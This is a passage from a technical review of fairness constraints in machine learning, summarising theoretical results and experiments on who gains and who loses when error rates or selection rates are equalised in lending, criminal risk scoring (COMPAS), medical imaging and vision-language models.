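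Under equalised odds, by contrast, the rule with the fewest errors rejects everyone in both groups and makes 600 errors. The score is so inaccurate for group A that the lender can't accept A's qualified applicants without also accepting many unqualified ones. It would then have to accept unqualified members of group B at the same rate, and there are 800 of them. Group B loses all its loans, even though it started with lower acceptance rates among both qualified and unqualified applicants.

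The guarantee also depends on treating selection as a benefit. Predictive equality equalises the share of unqualified people whom the classifier accepts in each group. When the positive class is the favourable one, as in lending, a rise in this share counts as an improvement for the disadvantaged group, even though the additional borrowers will default.

Finally, the theorem starts from an unconstrained classifier that already uses the sensitive attribute. It does not cover a lender that replaces a classifier that ignores the attribute with a fair one that uses it. Yang and colleagues note that the advantaged group may differ between classifiers that use the attribute and those that don't.

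### When a stricter constraint makes everyone worse off

Real developers choose from a limited family of classifiers, such as those with linear boundaries, rather than having the best possible one, and they use a stand-in for the rate they want to equalise. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) studies this situation using a linear support vector machine with the covariance constraint from *Fairness Constraints*. That is Zafar and colleagues' constraint for disparate impact, not their constraint for disparate mistreatment.

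Hu and Chen define a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a positive label. They track each person's label as the developer reduces *ε*, the largest covariance allowed. Labels change only at certain values of *ε*, called breakpoints. Between breakpoints, a stricter constraint raises the classifier's loss without changing anyone's label. When a label does change, the change does not necessarily help the disadvantaged group.

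As a result, a stricter constraint can increase the developer's loss and lower the welfare of both groups. Hu and Chen conclude that always choosing the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics that a planner should prefer an option everyone else prefers. In census income data, they found that neither men's nor women's welfare consistently rose or fell as *ε* changed.

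Part of this result comes from using covariance as a stand-in for the gap between the groups. A classifier can reduce its covariance without narrowing that gap, so some of the "fairer" classifiers that Hu and Chen criticise may be fairer only as measured by covariance. They reply that the same steps and breakpoints appear with other stand-ins, if the tolerance enters the optimisation problem in a similar way.

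Hu and Chen's finding is consistent with Yang and colleagues' guarantee that a stricter tolerance never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate. The guarantee applies to the best attribute-aware classifier and the exact rate, whereas Hu and Chen's classifier must use a single straight boundary for both groups and controls only the covariance.

Hu and Chen also show that any set of a classifier's decisions matches those a planner would make to maximise social welfare under some weighting of individuals. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much they gain from the favourable decision. A developer who equalises error rates implicitly chooses such weights, and Hu and Chen suggest examining whether anyone would defend them.

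### Members of a protected group who lose

A group's rate can rise even as some of its members lose. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show this for methods that use the sensitive attribute in training but not in decisions. They tested Zafar and colleagues' method for disparate impact on 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring.

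The constrained classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates, partly by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some less experienced men because theirs was long. Without the constraint, it would have hired those women. These women are masked candidates in Yang and colleagues' sense, because their features made them look like men.

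Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers added bias to the data by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. On the half of the records kept for testing, the constraint turned 43 predicted admissions into rejections. Most of these applicants were men, because the other features were only a weak guide to sex, but 5 were women, the group the constraint was supposed to help.

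Direct use of the sensitive attribute avoids this harm. Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to accept a given share of each group is to rank people within each group by their probability of being qualified and accept those at the top, which amounts to a separate threshold for each group. A blind rule that accepts the same shares can be no more accurate. Group thresholds can also satisfy a "do no harm" condition, under which nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would have had without the constraint.

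If the other features reveal everyone's group, a flexible enough method that doesn't use the group attribute can still reproduce the separate thresholds exactly. It then meets the statistical definition of no disparate treatment, even though it treats the groups as differently as a rule that uses the attribute openly.

These results mainly concern selection rates, although Lipton and colleagues also show that setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to equalise false positive rates. They caution that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity, but the same kind of harm can occur under it. In the three-cell example, the blind rule with equal true positive rates rejected ten qualified members of B whom the original classifier had accepted.

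Wang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Impact of Split Classifiers on Group Fairness*, give another argument for using the attribute. They compare a blind classifier with a separate classifier for each group, with no fairness constraint on either. If the developer knows the full distribution of the data, no group performs worse on average with its own classifier than with the blind one. This also holds when performance is measured by the larger of a group's FPR and FNR, so separate classifiers can lower that larger rate for one group without raising it for another.

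Separate classifiers help most when two groups have similar features but those features predict the true label differently in each group. They bring no benefit if the features predict the label in the same way for both groups, or if the groups have no features in common. With limited data, separate classifiers are no longer guaranteed to do at least as well for each group as a shared one. Wang and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on too few members of a group may perform badly on that group.

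### When the constraint measures the wrong benefit

A regulator who wants to help a group has to decide what its members value. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) examine what happens when the regulator gets this wrong. In their model, a bank maximises its revenue and may use the sensitive attribute. The regulator assigns a value to each loan and requires the two groups to have the same average value. If every loan counts equally, this requirement is demographic parity. If only loans to people who will repay count, and each group's total is scaled by its base rate, the requirement is equal opportunity.

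In one of their examples, every borrower benefits equally from a loan, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. Each group has three equally common types of borrower. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

| Type of borrower | Group 0: would repay | Group 0: gets a loan | Group 1: would repay | Group 1: gets a loan |
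|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | yes | 100% | yes |
| Second | 75% | yes | 0% | no |
| Third | 25% | no | 0% | no |

Two thirds of group 0 and one third of group 1 get loans, so group 1 is the disadvantaged group. But group 1 has the higher TPR, since all its creditworthy members get loans, compared with six in seven of those in group 0 (1.5 ÷ 1.75).

Equal opportunity requires the bank to close this gap. Lending to the third type in group 0 would lose too much money, so the bank instead refuses one in seven of the creditworthy borrowers in group 1. The share of group 1 with a loan falls from 33% to 29%, while group 0 keeps all its loans. The constraint harms group 1, which already had fewer loans, and benefits nobody.

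Yang and colleagues' theorem predicts the same outcome, because it defines the advantaged group by the rate the constraint targets. By that definition, group 1 is advantaged and is expected to lose. The example shows that the group with the higher TPR may be the one that needs help.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a constraint of this kind never harms the disadvantaged group if the same group is disadvantaged under both the regulator's assumed values and people's real values. The regulator doesn't need to know the exact values. In that case, everyone in the disadvantaged group who would have got a loan without the constraint still gets one. If the regulator's assumed values point to the wrong group, the constraint can't help the group that is really disadvantaged and may harm it.

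They also provide a test for regulators who know roughly how wrong their assumed values might be. If every real value is within a factor of *α* of the assumed one, the constraint is safe when one group's assumed welfare is more than *α*² times the other's. For example, if the values could be off by a factor of up to 1.5, one group's assumed welfare would have to be more than 2.25 times the other's.

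The model assumes that, on average, a loan leaves no type of borrower worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that their results would hold without this assumption, but their proof of the no-harm theorem needs it. The proof shows that the disadvantaged group gets more loans, and relies on the assumption to treat them as gains. If those loans go to people who will probably default and end up worse off, the group can lose even though the regulator has correctly identified it as disadvantaged.

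### Loans that borrowers do not repay

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study harmful loans directly. Their measure of a group's well-being is its average credit score after the lending decisions. A borrower with a probability *ρ* of repaying can expect a change in score of

*Δ* = *c₊ρ* + *c₋*(1 − *ρ*)

where *c₊* is the gain from repaying and *c₋*, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. People who don't get a loan keep their old score. The effect on a group is the sum of these expected changes divided by the number of people in the group.

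Suppose that repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then helps the borrower, on average, if the chance of repayment is above 67%. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it needs a chance above 80%. An invented disadvantaged group has 100 members:

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected change per loan | Group average if the bank lends to everyone at this level and above |
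|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +35 points | +7 points |
| 70% | 20 | +5 points | +8 points |
| 50% | 60 | −25 points | −7 points |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to 20% of the group, and the average score rises by 7 points. If a fairness constraint makes it lend to 40%, the average rises by 8 points. If it must lend to 60%, the average rises by only 3 points. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm because the group would have done better without the constraint. If the bank must lend to more than 72%, the average falls, which they call active harm.

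Liu and colleagues call the graph of the average change against the selection rate an outcome curve. They prove that it is concave, so a group's gains from more lending shrink and can turn into losses. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each produce improvement, no change or decline, depending on the selection rate they lead the bank to adopt. In some settings, demographic parity causes a decline and equal opportunity does not. Under what they describe as a mild assumption, a bank that maximises profit without either constraint never causes a decline. In the example, this is because the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a gain.

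These results fit with Yang and colleagues' theorem for attribute-aware classifiers. In both, a constraint can bring the disadvantaged group more acceptances, but the people it adds will be less likely to repay. Yang and colleagues count the acceptances as a benefit, while Liu and colleagues subtract the damage that defaults cause.

The model tends to understate the harm of being refused. A creditworthy applicant who is turned down keeps the same score, so the only effect of a high false negative rate in the model is that a group falls further behind. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain how to include a direct harm from refusal. Constraints are less likely to cause a decline if the bank underestimates how many members of the disadvantaged group would repay, because some of the additional loans then go to people who are more likely to repay than the bank predicts.

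If someone can predict how loans will change people's scores, Liu and colleagues see a more direct approach than equalising rates. The bank could accept a limited loss of profit and choose the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most. In the example, it would lend to everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying and no one else.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, extend this model to ask what happens to the lender when the same people apply again. They compare two aims. Egalitarian fairness reduces the gap between the groups and may accept fewer members of the advantaged group to do it, a form of levelling down. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, improves the position of the worse-off group and never lowers either group's acceptance rate.

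Lending to people just below the break-even point costs the lender very little, and those who repay are better risks when they return. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender with a Rawlsian aim can therefore do better by giving fairness substantial weight than by giving it little or none. This holds if accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point, rather than refusing them, lowers what that person later costs the lender on average. For a lender with an egalitarian aim, the result also requires that the lender gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged group, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged group.

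The lender can gain even when borrowers do not. If the lender's loss counts classification errors, it can fall because a borrower has defaulted and is now such a poor risk that the right decision is obvious. Similarly, refusals can damage qualified people's prospects so badly that they stop being qualified, and refusing them again no longer counts as a false negative. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that policies that harm people can then score well on a measure based on false negatives.

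### Where the results agree and differ

In all these models, a decision maker pursues its own objective and satisfies the constraint in the way that sacrifices least of that objective. An equality constraint limits the difference between two rates but not their levels, so the decision maker may satisfy it by making one group, or both, worse off. None of the results shows that this always happens, and the same theorems allow for cases in which the disadvantaged group, or even everyone, gains.

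The results differ mainly in whether the classifier can use people's group and in what counts as a benefit.

| Result | Can the classifier use the group? | What counts as a benefit | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, attribute-aware | Yes | A higher value of the targeted rate | The advantaged group |
| Yang and colleagues, attribute-blind | No | A higher value of the targeted rate | Either group or both |
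| Hu and Chen | No | A positive label | Either group or both |
| Lipton and colleagues | No | A positive label | Some members of the disadvantaged group, even if the group gains |
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | Yes | The real value of a loan to the borrower | The disadvantaged group, if the regulator misidentifies it |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | A higher credit score after the decision | The disadvantaged group, if too many of the additional borrowers default |

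The guarantees for the disadvantaged group all require a classifier that uses the sensitive attribute, which is disparate treatment in the statistical sense. Yang and colleagues point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from openly using an applicant's race or gender to decide on a loan. In lending, the field's most common example, the law therefore rules out the classifiers that have these guarantees.

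## Experiments on what equal error rates cost and whom

In theory, a constraint on error rates can help or harm either group. To tell what it did in a particular case, readers need each group's error rates before and after the constraint. Many experiments report only overall accuracy and the gap between the groups, but that gap can shrink because one group's error rate fell or because the other's rose.

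### Artificial data with one gap

Zafar and colleagues first tested their covariance constraint on artificial data, which let them decide how hard each group would be to classify. Their first dataset had 10,000 people with two features each. The two groups were equal in size, and half of each group was truly positive. Truly positive people had similar features in both groups. Truly negative people were easy to recognise in group 1, but in group 0 they looked much like truly positive people.

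The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on half of the data, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. Without a constraint, the classifier classified 85% of people correctly. The false negative rate was 14% in both groups, but the false positive rate was 25% in group 0 and 6% in group 1.

Constraining the gap in false positive rates (FPRs) between the groups rotated the decision boundary. Some false positives in group 0 moved to the negative side, which lowered that group's FPR. But some members of group 1 whom the classifier had correctly labelled negative moved to the positive side, which raised that group's FPR. The gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2, and accuracy fell to 80%.

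The results table in the paper gives only accuracy and the two gaps, but the equal group sizes and base rates make it possible to work out a little more. With half of each group truly positive, a group's overall error rate is the average of its FPR and FNR, so

group 0's overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) + (D_FPR + D_FNR)/4

group 1's overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) − (D_FPR + D_FNR)/4

By this calculation, the constraint doubled group 1's overall error rate from 10% to 20%, while the rate for group 0, which it was meant to help, barely changed at about 20%. Since group 0 had fewer false positives but no fewer errors overall, its FNR must have risen.

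When Zafar and colleagues constrained only the FPRs, classifiers that could use the sensitive attribute kept their accuracy at 85% but developed an FNR gap where there had been none. The gap was 25 points with their own method and 21 points with Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds. In both cases group 0, which had started with more false positives, ended up with more false negatives. Constraining both rates nearly removed the new gap but lowered accuracy to 83% with Zafar and colleagues' method and 80% with Hardt and colleagues'. Zafar and colleagues' method also still left an FPR gap of 7 points.

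### When both rates differ

In the second dataset, the gaps had opposite signs, so one shift of the boundary could narrow both. The FPR was 14% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, while the FNR was 31% in group 0 and 12% in group 1. Whether the constraint was on the FPRs, the FNRs or both, it reduced both gaps to 1 point and lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%.

In the third dataset, group 0 was harder to classify and had the higher rate of both errors, with an FPR of 33% against 8% and an FNR of 26% against 12%. Constraining only the FNRs made the classifier label more of group 0 positive. This correctly identified more of its positive members but mislabelled many of its negative ones, and the FPR gap grew from 25 points to 55. Constraining both rates brought both gaps close to zero but reduced accuracy from 80% to 69%.

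The last two columns of this table come from the formula above.

| Dataset | Constraint | Accuracy | D_FPR | D_FNR | Overall error, group 0 | Overall error, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 20% | 10% |
| First | FPR | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 21% | 20% |
| Second | None | 0.78 | −0.16 | 0.19 | 23% | 21% |
| Second | FPR, FNR or both | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 25% | 25% |
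| Third | None | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 30% | 10% |
| Third | FPR | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 28% | 18% |
| Third | FNR | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 38% | 8% |
| Third | Both | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 32% | 30% |

Equalising both rates left both groups with more errors in the second and third datasets. This is levelling down if measured by overall error rate, but some of the additional errors may have helped the people misclassified. In the second dataset, the constraint probably gave group 0 more positive labels, which would be an advantage if a positive label meant a loan.

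Zafar and colleagues also built a simple baseline. It trains an ordinary classifier, finds its mistakes on the group with the higher error rate, and retrains with increasing penalties on those mistakes until the gap closes. The baseline sometimes failed badly. On the third dataset, with both rates constrained, it classified only 38% of people correctly, worse than guessing, and left an FPR gap of 43 points in the other direction. Hardt and colleagues' method closed both gaps on that dataset with 67% accuracy.

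The researchers designed these datasets to produce particular patterns of error, so the results show that each pattern is possible but not how common it is.

### COMPAS and the missing group rates

Zafar and colleagues' real data covered 5,278 Black and white defendants. All the methods could use race, age, sex, number of prior offences and the degree of the charge. The unconstrained classifier classified 66.8% of defendants correctly. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 53%, so using the features raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

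The gaps were 0.18 in FPR and −0.30 in FNR. As in the second artificial dataset, they had opposite signs, and constraining either rate narrowed both gaps. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the FPR gap, then the FNR gap.

| Constraint | Zafar and colleagues | Simple baseline | Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.660, 0.06, −0.14 | 0.643, 0.03, −0.11 | 0.659, 0.02, −0.08 |
| FNR | 0.662, 0.03, −0.10 | 0.660, 0.00, −0.07 | 0.653, −0.06, −0.01 |
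| Both | 0.661, 0.03, −0.11 | 0.660, 0.01, −0.09 | 0.645, −0.01, −0.01 |

The covariance constraint lowered accuracy by less than one point but left a clear gap in false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues' method nearly closed the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The simple baseline had done badly on artificial data, but here it did slightly better than the covariance constraint. When both rates were constrained, its gaps were smaller and its accuracy was almost the same.

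Readers cannot tell from these figures who gained. In the last cell, the two races have almost equal error rates and accuracy is 64.5%, but given the number of reoffenders of each race, very different outcomes fit those figures. Both races might have an FPR of about 17% and an FNR of about 56%. Black defendants who would not reoffend would then be labelled high-risk half as often as before, and such white defendants about as often as before. Or both races might have an FPR of about 35% and an FNR of about 36%. Then nothing would have improved for Black defendants who would not reoffend, and such white defendants would be labelled high-risk twice as often as before. The scores may not allow exactly these two outcomes, but readers could not distinguish them from a table of gaps.

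### Equal benefit and preferred impact

In their experiments on preference-based fairness, Zafar and colleagues measured what each group received by the share of its members labelled positive, so the results concern demographic parity, not equal error rates.

One experiment used 20,000 artificial people, half of them truly positive, and a separate classifier for each group. Together the classifiers labelled 87% of people correctly, and they gave positive labels to 16% of group 0 and 85% of group 1. Requiring equal benefit cut accuracy to 57%, not far above a coin toss, because it gave positive labels to truly negative members of group 0 and withheld them from truly positive members of group 1.

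Under preferred impact, which requires each group to do at least as well as under equal benefit, accuracy was 76%. Both groups received more positive labels than under equal benefit, and 86% of group 1 was labelled positive. The classifier no longer labelled truly positive members of group 1 as negative, but it still labelled some truly negative members of group 0 as positive. It did not satisfy preferred treatment, because group 0's classifier would have labelled more of group 1 positive (96%).

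Enforcing preferred treatment alone left accuracy at 87%, almost unchanged. The unconstrained classifiers violated the condition only slightly, since group 0 would have received the beneficial outcome 20% of the time under group 1's classifier, instead of 16% under its own.

The comparison between 57% and 76% exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by equalising benefits. The equal-benefit classifier had to apply one rule to everyone without using the sensitive attribute, whereas the preferred-impact classifier could use a separate rule for each group. Some of the 19-point gap may come from this difference. Zafar and colleagues did not test an equal-benefit classifier with separate rules.

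Zafar and colleagues repeated the experiment on three real datasets, which were the Adult census records labelled by income, COMPAS, and New York police stops from 2012. Classifiers with preferred treatment were about as accurate as unconstrained ones. Classifiers with preferred impact were more accurate than equal-benefit ones on all three datasets, but substantially so only on the police stops. Requiring both conditions gave mixed results, and on the Adult data the classifier was slightly less accurate than one with equal benefit. They suspect that splitting the data by group left each classifier with too few examples.

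On the police data, the unconstrained classifiers favoured Black pedestrians, because officers had found weapons on 15% of the white people they stopped and 3% of the Black people. The records cover only people whom officers chose to stop, so a classifier trained on them may favour a group simply because the police stopped its members on weaker grounds.

### Gains and losses in standard toolkits

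Most developers who want to equalise error rates use published software. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, ran the introductory examples for two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and plotted each group's results before and after the fairness adjustment.

One experiment used Fairlearn to train decision trees on the Adult income data, constraining selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. The trees were deeper than in the original example so that the model could distinguish between men and women. Each constraint raised the rate for the group that had been behind and lowered it for the group that had been ahead. Men's rate fell under the constraints on selection rates and true positive rates, and women's fell under the constraint on true negative rates. Reweighting the training data with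 the IBM toolkit produced the same pattern on German credit records. Some of the toolkit's other examples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, but they use the term more broadly than the definition given earlier. They include any loss to a better-off group that does not help the worse-off group, even if the worse-off group gains in some other way. One group did gain in their toolkit experiments, so the results do not fit the narrower definition.

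The pattern matches Yang and colleagues' theorem for attribute-aware classifiers, and Mittelstadt and colleagues explain it similarly. Developers look for the most accurate model that is sufficiently equal, and changing the most uncertain decisions in both groups closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other group's level would mean changing decisions the classifier is more confident about.

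The experiments do not show whether the losses were avoidable. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the usual practice of reducing each group's result to a single difference. They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which require every group to reach a set level, such as a true positive rate of at least 80%. A group already above the minimum does not have to get worse.

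Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a stricter case of levelling down from computer vision. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) tested a range of image tasks and found that most methods for equalising true positive rates did so by lowering the average rate for every group. None of the methods measured error rates on separate data during development. Large image models can fit their training data perfectly, so the errors they will make on new images cannot be seen in that data. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that these methods probably closed the gaps by making the models worse overall.

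### The no-harm criterion

One response to levelling down is to prohibit it. The no-harm criterion requires that a fairness method leave no group with a higher average loss than it had under ordinary training:

*R_z*(*h*) ≤ *R_z*(*h₀*) for every group *z*

Here *h₀* is the classifier trained without any fairness measure, *h* is the new one, and *R_z* is a classifier's average loss on group *z*. The no-harm criterion resembles preferred impact, but it requires each group to do at least as well as it already does, rather than at least as well as it would under equality. On its own it requires no improvement, since leaving the classifier unchanged satisfies it.

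*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used the criterion to test 13 methods on seven image datasets. Four contain photographs of people, two contain images of skin conditions, and one contains birds against misleading backgrounds. The paper measured each group's performance by accuracy, except on the medical images, where it used AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a malignant lesion, higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

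Tan and colleagues tried many settings for the ordinary model as well as for the fairness method, and chose the ordinary model whose results came closest to the best they had seen for each group. Researchers often compare a carefully adjusted fairness method with a carelessly trained ordinary model, which makes the method look better than it is.

For each fairness method, they then looked for a version that improved both groups. If there was none, they took one that helped the worse-off group at the other's expense, and only as a last resort one that harmed both. They made these choices on one set of images and checked the results on another. OxonFair could not handle one of the datasets, so there were 90 combinations of method and dataset. Adding up the published counts gives the following totals for the final check:

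| Effect compared with ordinary training | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 |
| The worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost | 9 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
| The better-off group gained and the worse-off group lost | 13 |

Harm to both groups was the most common result, even though Tan and colleagues had deliberately selected the most favourable version of each method. Results on the first set of images did not reliably predict results on the second. On the first set, a method called DFR appeared to help both groups in all seven datasets, but on the second it did so in only two.

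RandAugment, which makes random changes to training images and was not designed for fairness, was the only method that helped both groups on every dataset. Its gains were sometimes tiny. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worse-off group rose from 83.8% to 83.9%. The four categories count a change of 0.1 percentage points the same as a large one, and some of the harms in the table are equally small.

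### Skin lesions

One of the medical datasets, HAM10000, has about 10,000 images of skin lesions, of which 14% are malignant. Tan and colleagues compared younger and older patients. The table shows four of the methods. A higher equalised-odds score means more nearly equal error rates. The AUC for the better-off group is the published AUC for the worse-off group plus the gap between the two groups.

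| Method | Equalised-odds score | AUC, worse-off group | AUC, better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.8 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| GapReg | 98.2 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| OxonFair | 99.3 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Bias Mimicking | 85.7 | 86.5 | 89.5 |
| RandAugment | 88.4 | 84.7 | 89.7 |

GapReg, which adds a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss, almost equalised the error rates but made the model worse at telling malignant lesions from benign ones in both age groups. Bias Mimicking, which changes how the training images are sampled, improved the ranking of lesions most for the worse-off group and also improved it for the other, but its error rates were slightly less equal than those of the ordinary model. A hospital that chose a model by its equalised-odds score would therefore reject the one that ranked lesions best for the worse-off group.

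The results do not show how many cancers each model would miss, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks lesions, and Tan and colleagues' main results do not give the FPR and FNR for each group. They also report the ordinary model's equalised-odds score as 86.8 in one table and 88.2 in another, so that score is uncertain. The discrepancy is larger than the difference between ordinary training and Bias Mimicking in the table above, but much smaller than GapReg's improvement.

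### Training for the worst-off group

Another response is to stop aiming for equality. Worst-group training chooses the classifier whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise over *h*: max over *z* of *R_z*(*h*)

This measure counts only the loss of the worst-off group, so harming a better-off group improves it only if doing so helps the worst-off one. If two groups start with losses of 0.3 and 0.1, raising the second to 0.3 would make them equal but would not improve the measure. Lowering the first to 0.25 would improve it, even if the second rose to 0.2.

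Tan and colleagues tested a version of this called GroupDRO. It worked as intended on Fitz17k, a dataset of skin conditions grouped by skin type. AUC rose from 88.4 to 90.1 for the worse-off group and from about 91.3 to 92.0 for the better-off group. But on five of the seven datasets, GroupDRO left both groups worse off than ordinary training did. On FairFace, where the task was to identify people's ethnicity and the groups were men and women, accuracy for the worse-off group fell from 66.3% to 65.2%.

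GroupDRO is supposed to raise the accuracy of the worse-off group, but it lowered that accuracy more often than it raised it, though most of the drops were small. The method aims to reduce the worst group's loss on the training data, and that reduction does not necessarily carry over to new images. This may be the same problem that Zietlow and colleagues found in other image methods.

### Vision-language models

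Tan and colleagues also tested models that combine images with text. Some of these match pictures with captions, and others answer questions such as whether the person in a photograph has wavy hair. The researchers did not train them on the tasks.

A model can score well on equalised odds and still make many errors, with far more for one group than another. When identifying wavy hair in celebrity photographs, the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 97.4 on equalised odds, compared with 81.9 for the ordinary model trained on the task. But LLaVA was right about only 45% of the photographs, compared with 87% for the ordinary model, and was 21 percentage points less accurate for one sex than for the other. Its FPRs and FNRs were similar for both sexes, but its overall error rates were very different because wavy hair is more common in one sex in these photographs.

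For CLIP, one of the caption-matching models, Tan and colleagues report results with and without SFID, a method for reducing bias. With SFID, error rates became more equal, and the equalised-odds score rose from 83.7 to 95.7. But both groups did worse, as with GapReg on the skin lesions. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.4% for the worse-off group and from about 83.4% to 80.1% for the better-off group.

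Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. Averaged over the datasets, the gap in accuracy between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points as LLaVA went from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters. For Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 2.1 in the middle one, then rose to 3.2 in the largest. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

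### COMPAS with each group's errors

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) fill part of the gap left by the original COMPAS experiment. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, they report the number of errors for each group before and after applying a fairness constraint. They used Fairlearn to produce a series of models under equalised odds and compared the ordinary model with an adjusted one. The true label was whether police arrested the person again within two years.

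The counts cover 1,244 people, divided into Black defendants and everyone else.

| | Black, ordinary model | Black, adjusted model | Others, ordinary model | Others, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested but labelled high-risk | 96 of 359 (27%) | 27 of 359 (8%) | 45 of 444 (10%) | 12 of 444 (3%) |
| Rearrested but labelled low-risk | 62 of 262 (24%) | 133 of 262 (51%) | 89 of 179 (50%) | 128 of 179 (72%) |
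| Labelled low-risk | 52% | 75% | 78% | 90% |

If a low-risk label leads to release, defendants in both groups gained. Altogether, 102 fewer people were labelled high-risk without later being rearrested. But 110 more people were labelled low-risk and later rearrested, which is worse for anyone they harmed. The total number of errors rose only from 292 to 300, so the constraint mainly replaced errors that hurt defendants with errors that help them.

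The adjusted model did not achieve equalised odds. The gap in wrongful high-risk labels fell from 17 points to 5, but the gap in wrongful low-risk labels fell only from 26 to 21. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were still nearly three times as likely as others to be labelled high-risk, about the same ratio as before. Both groups gained but remained unequal, whereas the usual worry about levelling down is that groups become equal because some people are made worse off.

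The result was more extreme under demographic parity. The adjusted model achieved near-equality by labelling all but 23 of the 1,244 people low-risk, so it barely separated those who would be rearrested from those who would not.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that even these figures overstate what is lost by making the model fairer. Police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, so rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending. Some Black defendants whom the adjusted model appears to have wrongly labelled low-risk may have been rearrested when a white person who behaved the same way would not have been. If so, a model that predicts rearrest less accurately could predict reoffending just as well.

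The study does not test this, because it has no record of who actually committed crimes. The argument also does little to explain the results for other defendants, among whom wrongful low-risk labels rose from 89 to 128. That group includes Hispanic defendants, who may also face biased policing, but also white defendants, for whom the authors do not suggest that arrests overstate crime.

The study's headline accuracy figures also require care, because they appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's own risk scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that accuracy for Black defendants fell by 31% under demographic parity and 6% under equalised odds. These figures come from the original COMPAS dataset, which they say cannot show who reoffended. Measured against rearrest, accuracy for Black defendants under equalised odds fell only from 74.6% to 74.2%.

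The size of the effects also depends on the baseline model. The ordinary model in the demographic-parity comparison wrongly labelled 63 Black defendants high-risk, while the one in the equalised-odds comparison wrongly labelled 96, although both were supposed to represent standard practice.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report a similar pattern in mortgages, from an earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, who trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019 and then constrained its approval rates to be nearly equal. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for other applicants. The average loan fell by 36%, and the model's FPR more than quadrupled.

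In that study, the true label was the lender's past decision, so a false positive was an applicant whom the model approved and the lender had refused. Some of those applicants may have been creditworthy and unfairly refused, and others may have been unable to repay. The data do not distinguish between them, so the additional approvals do not show how many borrowers were better off.

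## Error-rate gaps in systems used on people

Experimenters can train the same classifier with and without a fairness constraint and compare the results. People who study a system in use normally see only the version that a court, police force or city chose to run. They can count its errors if someone recorded what happened afterwards, but they rarely have a version with equal error rates to compare it with.

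### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters checked the scores. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then looked for later arrests in court and jail records, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

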